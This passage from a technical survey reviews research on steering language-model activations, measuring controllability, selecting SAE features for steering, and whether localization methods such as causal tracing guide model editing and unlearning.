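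Restoration shows that at least one value of the component produces the desired answer on the corrupted prompt. But the researcher gets that value from a matched clean prompt on which the model already gives that answer. An engineer steering a deployed model usually has no such prompt and must choose a direction and a strength before seeing the inputs.

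## Controllability: when changing a component changes behaviour as intended

Real steering methods fail the strict test of control defined earlier, which requires the intended effect for every chosen value on every input, without excessive side effects. Researchers therefore have to measure how far and in what way a method falls short.

### What a claim of control has to report

Let $m(x;\alpha)$ be the metric on input $x$ when the researcher adds $\alpha$ times a direction to a component's activation. Five measurements describe how much control this gives:

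- the range of outcomes, meaning all the values of $m(x;\alpha)$ that some permitted $\alpha$ produces;
- the response to dose, meaning how $m(x;\alpha)$ changes as $\alpha$ increases;
- the share of inputs on which the output moves as intended;
- selectivity, meaning how little the intervention changes other behaviours;
- the cost in fluency or ability at the strength that produces the effect.

Results can be good on one of these and bad on another. In the two-head model, with the score $s=a_1+a_2+c-4$, suppose the engineer may set $c$ anywhere from $-5$ to $5$. Each unit of $c$ adds exactly one to the score on both inputs, so the response to dose is perfect. The score ranges from $-7$ to $+3$ on input B, so the engineer can produce either answer, but it ranges from $+1$ to $+11$ on input A, so the answer there never changes. Setting $c$ below $-4$ also changes the answer to the unrelated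 yes-or-no question, the side effect described earlier.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a widely used measure of how a model's output responds to steering strength. They steered models on questions with two possible answers, using seven strengths from $-1.5$ to $1.5$. They then fitted a straight line to the logit difference between the desired answer and the other one, and called its slope steerability. If the logit difference rises from 1 to 3 as the strength goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 2. A positive slope doesn't mean that any answer changed. If the logit difference starts at $-10$ and the slope is 2, the desired answer would overtake the other only at a strength above 5, well outside the range they tested.

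### A direction that sets the language of the answer

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, reports most of the five measurements for a single behaviour, the language in which a model writes. The experiments covered seven models from four families, with between about 1 and 27 billion parameters. For each layer, Srivastav collected activations on thousands of parallel sentences in two languages, broke their variation down into its main directions, and kept the one that best separated the languages. With $d$ for this direction, scaled to length one, and $\Delta$ for the average distance between the languages along it, steering replaces the residual stream $h$ with

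$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d.$$

A strength of 1 therefore moves an average English activation to the average Chinese position on this axis.

In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese at layer 18 of 24 with $\alpha=5$ produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese. Steering with a random direction of the same length produced only 2.7%, so the effect comes from the direction and not from the size of the change to the activations.

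Srivastav measured the cost on 200 school science questions from a benchmark called ARC-Easy.

| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a valid answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering is the best method here if judged only by language, but it destroyed the model's ability to answer. Moderate steering mostly damaged the format of the answers. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering.

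Control also depended on the direction of steering. Srivastav tested many layers and steering strengths and counted the outputs that were in the target language without heavy repetition. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs met this standard when steering from Chinese to English, but only 6.6% did in the opposite direction. Steering towards English was easier in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier.

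Srivastav tested whether the model needs the axis by ablating it, setting every activation's position along $d$ to that of $\mu$, the average activation over both languages. Without ablation, about 89% of Qwen 3.5-2B's characters were Chinese in runs where it would ordinarily write Chinese. Ablating the axis in early or middle layers barely changed this figure, but doing so at the last layer lowered it to 17.6%. Yet steering towards English worked over a broad range of layers. At layer 18, a strength of 2 reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.3%. Srivastav interprets the drop at the last layer as a fallback to English and does not conclude that the axis is strictly necessary for the model to represent language.

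The two results differ partly because the interventions differ in size. Ablation moves a typical Chinese activation to the midpoint between the languages, as steering with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ would on average. The successful steering at layer 18 pushed four times as far. The model can keep writing Chinese without a Chinese reading on this axis, presumably because other directions or later layers also carry the language, but a strongly English reading overrides them. An engineer can therefore use the axis to get English output, even though the model can write Chinese without it.

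### Reachability in control theory

Control engineers have their own definition of controllability, which applies to systems whose state changes over time in response to inputs. A state is reachable from a starting state if some sequence of inputs leads to it, and a system is controllable if every state is reachable. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) applies these definitions to prompting and separates a model's internal state from its output, because being able to reach a state doesn't guarantee being able to reach a particular output.

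The definition is too easy to satisfy when interventions on activations are unrestricted, because overwriting the final residual stream at the last position can produce almost any next token. Reachability becomes informative once the experimenter limits the inputs, for example to one direction and a range of strengths. The reachable set is then the range of outcomes in the list above.

The idea of a starting state also carries over. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes outputs reachable from one context from those reachable from at least a share $1-\lambda$ of contexts, which is 90% when $\lambda=0.1$. Neither set has a formula, so researchers estimate both by sampling. In one experiment, they tried to control the formality of Gemma3-4B's text by correcting the model turn by turn, but after five turns they still could not reach most of the range of formality. *GenCtrl* (2026), which provides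 the statistical guarantees for such estimates, found that current language and image models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. These experiments act on prompts and dialogue, so they do not measure steering directly, but the same estimation method would work for steering strengths.

Control theory's definition lets the engineer choose a different input for each starting state, whereas an ordinary steering vector has one strength for all prompts. Suppose two prompts have scores of $-2$ and $-8$, and steering adds $\alpha$ to both. Setting $\alpha=3$ makes the first score positive, and $\alpha=9$ does the same for the second. But a fixed strength of 3 leaves the second score negative, and a fixed strength of 9 may wreck the text on the first prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for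 others. To address this, the paper uses the model's activations to predict, before the whole text is generated, whether a steering attempt will succeed.

Control engineers would use feedback, measuring the remaining error and correcting in proportion to it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows that several common steering methods amount to proportional controllers and share their known weakness, which is that a constant disturbance leaves a persistent error. Suppose each layer pushes the activation 1 unit away from its target and the controller removes half of the existing error. An error of 2 then stays at $2-1+1=2$ indefinitely. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) measures the activation at each layer and scales the correction to the activation's distance from a target. This would automatically give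 the two prompts above different steering strengths.

Feedback of this kind controls the value measured along a direction, which is a proxy for the behaviour the engineer wants to control. A steering controller can therefore hit its target exactly while the model's output is still wrong.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains much of this variation by splitting the effect of a steering vector into three factors. The paper represents a concept by a set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and measures the concept's expression as the total probability $q$ of those tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 for tokens in the set and 0 otherwise, then $q=\sum_i r_i p_i$.

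1. Adding a small vector $v$ to the activation $h$ changes the logits by approximately $u=J_h v$. The matrix $J_h$, called the Jacobian, lists how much each logit responds to a small change in each coordinate of $h$.
2. The function that turns logits into probabilities, the softmax, changes the probability of token $i$ by approximately $p_i(u_i-\bar u)$, where $\bar u=\sum_j p_j u_j$ is the average logit change, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average.
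3. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives $\Delta q\approx\sum_i p_i r_i(u_i-\bar u)$. This is the covariance of $r$ and $u$ under the model's output probabilities.
4. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\Delta q \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(J_hv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\,J_hv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

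Capacity measures how much moving along the direction changes the output overall. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the concept's probability. It is largest when $q$ is one half and falls towards zero as $q$ approaches 0 or 1. Alignment measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over the others.

Suppose a model continues a prompt with "Paris", "Rome" or "the", with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and an engineer wants "Paris". A steering vector raises the logit for "Paris" by 1, lowers the one for "Rome" by 1 and leaves the one for "the" unchanged. The average logit change, weighted by probability, is $0.2-0.6=-0.4$, so the predicted gain in the probability of "Paris" is $0.2\times(1+0.4)=0.28$. The table compares this case with three others.

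| Case | Logit changes (Paris, Rome, "the") | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Predicted change for Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $+1,\,-1,\,0$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.875 | $+0.28$ |
| Low capacity | $+0.1,\,-0.1,\,0$ | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.875 | $+0.028$ |
| Poor alignment | $+1,\,+2,\,0$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | $-0.25$ | $-0.08$ |
| Paris at 0.001, Rome at 0.799 | $+1,\,-1,\,0$ | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.14 | $+0.0018$ |

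In the third row, the vector raises the logit for Paris but makes Paris less likely, because Rome's logit rises more. A direction for "European capital" might do this. Capacity would be zero if the vector raised all three logits equally, since softmax depends only on their differences.

The formula approximates the gain for small steps. The exact gain for the low-capacity row is 0.029, close to the predicted 0.028, but for the original row it is 0.36, well above the predicted 0.28.

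The last row uses the original vector on a prompt where Paris is very unlikely. Responsiveness falls, as expected, but capacity also halves and alignment drops from 0.875 to 0.14. All three factors weight tokens by their probability, so changing the context tends to move them together. An engineer therefore can't always adjust one factor while holding the others fixed, even though they are separate terms in a product.

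#### Tests of the three factors

Shafran and Geva tested four models of between 7 and 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on 50 concepts. To check capacity, they steered along 64 random directions and found that the change in the output closely matched the predicted change. Sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Vectors built from a difference of averages, like the Rome-to-Paris direction, had 90% more capacity than random ones and 26% more than the directions of linear probes.

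For responsiveness, they examined which tokens gained probability under steering. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is still 2,500 tokens, so the restriction is looser than the percentage suggests. Random directions gave the same result, which indicates that the context imposes the limit rather than the choice of direction.

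Alignment varied between contexts. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would promote a concept most efficiently in one context and tried it in another. It kept less than a tenth of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later layers. Alignment also depends on the position in the prompt. After "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position has the highest capacity, but a direction for "green" has an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at the earlier word is predicted to affect the answer 3.2 times as much as steering at the final position.

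The main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. Shafran and Geva measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment before steering, labelled the top quarter of cases for each factor high and the bottom quarter low, and then compared the effects of steering. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed that concept. With all three factors low, steering had practically no effect.

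For tiny steps, these results would follow from algebra alone, because the factors come from the formula for the effect, but the experiment found that the pattern also held at strengths people might use. Steering only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect at each step of generation raised a combined score for concept and fluency by 44% on average over steering the same number of random positions. The experiment measured each concept by its characteristic words, which works better for topics such as geography than for behaviours such as honesty that have few words of their own.

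### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that the steering vector pushed the model away from the desired answer. The average slope can hide this, since slopes of $+3$ on half the questions and $-1$ on the rest average $+1$. Low responsiveness can't explain these reversals, because they were measured in logit differences, which don't depend on how likely an answer was at the start. The vector must have changed the two logits differently across questions.

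They traced part of the variation to the format of the questions. Steering was more effective on a dataset about accepting correction when the desired answer was labelled B, and on one about the model's awareness of being a language model when it was labelled A. This happened even though the desired answer was labelled A as often as B, which should have prevented the vector from favouring either letter. Much of the variation in other datasets remained unexplained.

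Tan and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts generally worked on these too, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a problem for engineers, who mostly want to steer a model when it does not already behave as they wish.

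Because similar datasets were steerable in both models, later researchers looked for the explanation in the examples used to build the vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on 36 of these behaviours, found that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. It also helps if examples with and without the behaviour are well separated along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

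$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu^+-\mu^-\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations with and without the behaviour, and the denominator adds up the variances within the two groups. In one dimension, averages of 3 and 1 with variances of 1 give $4/2=2$. With variances of 4 the ratio falls to $4/8=0.5$. The correlation with steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation. It stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets.

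Researchers explain this correlation differently. Braun suggests that some behaviours do not correspond to a straight direction, so no single vector can capture them. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a good direction exists but that noisy examples give a poor estimate of it. In their synthetic data, the ratio correlated strongly with how well the vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). But they built that data around a true direction, so the experiment isn't evidence against Braun's view. Shafran and Geva's results on alignment support a third explanation, that the effective direction depends on the context. They may also explain why, in Braun's thesis, different prompt formats gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. If only a few dozen directions affect the output, two vectors can differ in thousands of others and still have the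 same effect.

A predictor based on activations alone can't show whether later layers use the information in them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering has no effect on concepts present in the activations but not aligned with the output. In five models, the rank correlation between its score, called linear accessibility, and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Scores from a small model predicted results in larger ones almost as well, so an engineer could screen concepts with less compute.

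Simpler guesses about which concepts steer well have failed. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Changing the routing could steer the text towards religion or money, but it worked less well for seven other concepts. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor their distinctness from other concepts predicted how strongly the concept responded. The concepts that responded strongly were also the most selective. For weaker ones, the intervention also promoted the words of other concepts, so strengthening it would probably not have been a good fix.

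### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. They also measured how well each method detects concepts, as the probability that it ranks a text containing the concept above one without it (0.5 for guessing).

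| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands, whose items are called features. An encoder computes how strongly each feature responds to an activation, and a decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the sum. Choosing the feature that best detects a concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Increasing the steering strength did not help, because every steering method made models follow instructions less well at higher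 strengths.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain the mismatch by separating features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output. For each feature, they multiplied the decoder direction by the model's final matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked token from the list. With $p$ for that token's probability, $\rho$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

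$$\left(1-\frac{\rho}{|V|}\right)p.$$

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. A feature in layer 8 of one model responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair. Amplifying an input feature changes what the model responds to, so the concept itself need not appear in the generated text.

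Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. On the AxBench concepts, it raised the steering score for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. The baselines come from Arad and colleagues' own repeat of the original experiment, without discarding any features. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is relative to the lower published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. They suggest that their baselines differ from the published scores because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge, which is a reason to distrust small differences between steering scores from separate papers.

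Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial defence of SAEs. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, removed those with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That may be so, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a method that works. Keeping only the best matches also favours SAEs. It shows that some features steer well, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a list.

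Even a feature with a large effect may require impractically strong steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured the strength needed to steer individual SAE features, after discarding those that barely changed the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 did not respond within the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. Late features may therefore need stronger steering even though they are closer to the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering, partly because an SAE can split one concept among several similar features.

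Shafran and Geva used the same distinction to make probes better at steering. They trained linear probes as usual but confined each one to the 128 directions with the highest capacity. The median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe therefore relies partly on directions that predict the concept but barely affect the output. The restricted probes often steered only about as well as a difference of averages, which is much easier to compute. Their advantage is that one direction can be used for both detection and steering.

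## Whether locating a behaviour shows where to change it

Meng and colleagues based their editing method, ROME, on a localization experiment. They restored activations in GPT-2 XL, found that the middle MLP layers had a large effect on factual answers, and designed ROME to edit one of those layers. The method worked, which seemed to confirm that the layer stores the fact. This reasoning treats a fact's location as evidence of where an edit will work, and a successful edit as evidence of where the fact is stored. Later experiments cast doubt on both inferences, although some kinds of localization do help with some kinds of change.

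### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the first inference fact by fact. They located 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' version of denoising, which corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the subject's name. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at one token at a time, and defined the middle layer's tracing effect as the largest fraction of the lost probability recovered at any token.

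They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}.$$

An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.2 to 0.9 scores $0.7/0.8$, or 0.875.

If editing works best where the model stores a fact, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to overwrite there. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was $-0.13$, which is weak and opposite to the predicted direction. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

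ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. But the result held for other measures of success, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and localization by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

Hase and colleagues also asked whether tracing would predict success at other kinds of edit. They call the original problem error injection, and they tried four variants of it.

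| Editing problem | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | The same | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more likely |
| Fact erasure | The same | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | The same | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | The same, with noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

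They attempted each with ROME, with a method called MEMIT that spreads a similar edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variance remained. This was true even for erasing a fact, where knowing its location would seem most useful.

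The partial exception was fact forcing by fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. Some connection is unsurprising, because fact forcing uses the same noised input as causal tracing and has the same goal. But there is no practical need to make a model answer correctly about a scrambled subject. Even for fact forcing, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact would work better than choosing layers from the tracing results.

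Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact because it overrides what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. Part $c$ in the two-head model is a simple case, since it contributes nothing on either input but changes the answer when set high enough. Hase and colleagues find such overriding puzzling in a transformer, because later layers depend on receiving the right input. It seems less puzzling given that ROME's numerical search finds a value that makes the whole model give the new answer. The search therefore already takes into account how later layers respond.

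Causal tracing did help with the choice of which token to edit. It highlighted the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the representation there than at other tokens.

### The same sign circuit in five models

Steering might depend on location more than weight editing does, because the researcher pushes along a fixed direction instead of searching for whatever value works. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the November 2026 study of sign errors by Agarwal and colleagues, tested this on five models that computed determinants of 4×4 matrices and solved integrals by parts. The researchers kept solutions in which the model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and otherwise calculated correctly. For example, one wrong minus led Qwen-2.5-72B to give a determinant as 323 instead of 83. With matched correct solutions, there were 3,253 cases. The researchers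 used 1,000 of them to choose layers and directions and the rest to test those choices.

The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream at every layer to measure how far the written sign led the other one. In 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. They identified a few late MLP layers in each model that added most to the lead. At two of these layers, they subtracted the sign direction, which separates the output scores for minus and plus. The table gives the results at the highest standard strength for held-out errors in which the model had written a minus.

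| Model | Determinant errors that peak late | Determinant signs flipped | Integration signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

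Phi-4 had the most consistently late errors but barely responded to steering. The highest flip rate, 93%, comes from only 14 cases, but the gap between Phi-4 and the other models is too large to be due to chance. Random directions of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 errors, so the effect in the other models is specific to the sign direction. The study is best read as a counterexample, because every model determined the sign late, which left too little variation in location to estimate how strongly location and steerability are related.

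Even in the models that responded, steering controlled the sign of the answer, not its correctness. In Llama, the same subtraction turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants into wrong plus signs and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. Applying it to every determinant would therefore break many right answers. In Mistral, it also broke 42 of 53 correct plus signs.

The researchers also tried restoring activations. They copied the average activation from Llama's correct runs with the same written sign into its errors, which repaired 8 of 189 errors at one layer and none at another. These layers carry a preference for minus in both right and wrong solutions, so the activations from correct runs add nothing that the errors lack. Steering at these layers gave some control over the sign, but restoring their activations was not sufficient to correct it.

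#### Why Phi-4 resists

Follow-up experiments on Phi-4 point to two causes, one of which is the size of the wrong sign's lead. On determinants, the median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in most of the other models and less in Mistral. Steering multiplied the lead by roughly 0.58, so a lead of 17.8 fell to about 10 and the model still wrote the wrong sign. The only two errors that flipped in this batch started with leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

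The other cause is redundancy. About fifteen MLP layers push towards the written sign, and on determinants the two that the researchers steered supply only 19% of the total MLP push. Replacing all fifteen layers' outputs with averages lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. Attention heads and self-repair may make up the difference. The size of the drop also depends on where the averages come from, since an average over solutions that mostly contain a minus would preserve much of the push.

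Phi-4 does respond to stronger interventions. At four times the highest standard strength, steering one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors. The researchers then calculated a separate strength for each error, using its lead and its measured response to steering. Even with this information, which an engineer would not normally have, they flipped only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

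Neither cause reliably predicts yet whether steering will work. Qwen's integration errors had a median lead of 17.3 logits in the first batch, nearly as large as Phi-4's on determinants, but steering still flipped 3 of 10. The paper also proposes that steering works on layers that always push towards minus and fails on layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Llama doesn't fit this, because its late layers are the clearest amplifiers of the five models, yet it had the highest steering success rate on integration.

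#### What the researchers predicted in advance

The researchers wrote down six predictions for each model, with numerical pass marks, before computing any held-out result for that model. They withdrew one pass mark for Gemma before taking measurements, which left 29 predictions, and 23 of them passed. The steering prediction for Llama is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers added it later and labelled it exploratory.

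Four of the six failed predictions were about Gemma, and all four failed narrowly. The researchers had named layers 55 and 58 in advance, but layers 58 and 60 contributed most in the held-out cases. The fifth prediction, about how often Mistral's decision came late, also failed narrowly. The sixth, about Qwen, failed clearly because minus and plus cases separated along the sign direction at layer 79 rather than at the two layers named in advance.

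All six predictions for Phi-4 were correct, including three that interventions would have little or no effect. So it is possible to predict that steering will have little effect on a model. But those three predictions can't have been based on the map of layers, because the map placed the decision in the same part of the network for Phi-4 as for the other models.

### A small trial as a forecast

An engineer could instead try a weak intervention first. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested this on 3,000 question-answering items with a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters. For each item, they built steering directions from statements with the right and wrong answers, then measured how steering changed the model's preference between the two answers, its answers to related questions and its general abilities. They counted an effect only if it passed a threshold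 that random directions rarely reach.

They tried to predict the outcome at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. Measures of location, such as how well the activations separated the two answers, added little to the forecast. The response at a strength of 0.1 was the best predictor. In three models, forecasts using it ranked a case where the outcome occurred above one where it didn't about 80% to 83% of the time, averaged over several outcomes.

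This is encouraging, but most of the interventions failed. In the main experiment, the best type of direction moved the target without measurable damage for 12.3% of items, compared with 8.9% for random directions. An intervention could also count as a success by shifting the model's preference without changing its answer. This difference matters because the shift may not grow in proportion to the strength of the intervention. In Phi-4, a weak push visibly reduced the wrong sign's lead, but at high strengths the reduction was only half to two thirds of what a linear forecast would give.

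### From a successful edit back to a location

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines the reverse inference, that a behaviour is located where editing changes it, using a well-known experiment on truthfulness. The experiment's method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of a 7-billion-parameter model. It selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and steers their activations towards the average for true answers. The model then gives more truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions.

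Wang and Veitch first compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, steered in the same way. Steering the selected heads worked far better. But they had used the same activations to choose the heads and to estimate the steering directions. If a head's activations are similar for true and false answers, they give a poor estimate of the direction, so steering that head might fail even if a better direction would work.

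They therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer true answers over false ones while restricting what the training could change, so that in each layer it added

$$(a\cdot o)\,Wb$$

to the residual stream. Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W$ is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. Training chooses the vectors $a$ and $b$, but $b$ may be nonzero only for the selected heads. With the 16 heads that the probes had picked, this worked about as well as training all the heads. With random heads, it often worked equally well.

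They then tried single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, 5 matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the 5 had scored highly on the probes. At that rate, about 213 of the model's 1,024 heads would match it. If only one head held the behaviour, and that head always matched the result, a matching head would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of being the right one.

The edits are only partly local. The vector $b$ confines the push to the chosen head, but the strength of the push depends on $a$, which can use the output of every head in the same layer. Other heads could therefore supply the information about when to intervene. This makes success at a random head less surprising, and it supports Wang and Veitch's conclusion that we learn little from the edit about what the head does in the unedited model.

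They accept that a successful edit shows the behaviour can be changed from that location. They think monitoring a behaviour through a few heads would require those heads to be its unique location, or at least necessary for it. They also say that if editing at a place works only as well as editing at a random one, that place is not the behaviour's location in any useful sense. That seems right for claims based on editing alone. The selected heads may still play a role in ordinary runs, but establishing that would take ablation or patching. They did have a slight advantage when the test measured the probabilities the model assigned to fixed true and false answers, rather than the text it generated.

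Random locations are therefore a fair control only if the researcher searches as hard for a good edit there as at the favoured one.

### Unlearning from a known location

When locating a behaviour doesn't help researchers change it, either the method found the wrong place or knowing the right place doesn't help. To tell which, researchers have put knowledge into weights they chose and then tried to remove it by further training, which is called unlearning.

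Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught models facts about fictitious authors. In the last stage of training, they taught the facts they would later try to remove, updating only a random tenth of the vectors that the MLPs write to the residual stream. They then ran unlearning either on that tenth or on a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods and two models, using the original tenth gave no reliable advantage in the balance between forgetting those facts and keeping the others (every $p$-value was above 0.3). The other tenth did about as well even when they trained each MLP's output to match that of a model that had never learned the facts to be removed.

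In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They inserted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses, into randomly chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They scored each unlearning method by how well the size or direction of its changes distinguished the weights that held the information from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. The best existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, although it removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as a method told which weights to change (0.915).

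The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the information. They fine-tuned each model on other people's details, then prompted it up to 200 times for the forgotten ones. The method with the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted recovery equally well.

The two studies are compatible. Both found that a model can stop giving an answer without changes to the weights that store it, and only *LACUNA* tested whether the answer comes back. But *LACUNA*'s main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the method with the correct weights also used a different training objective from the others. Lee and colleagues varied only the region. Repeating their comparison with *LACUNA*'s recovery test would show more clearly whether location matters. Ordinary training also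 doesn't confine facts to a chosen set of weights, so even that result might not apply to real models.

### Editing where a fact enters the computation

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case that localization can help. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, and found that edits guided by it were often no better than updating the entire model. They argue that tracing finds the wrong part of the mechanism.

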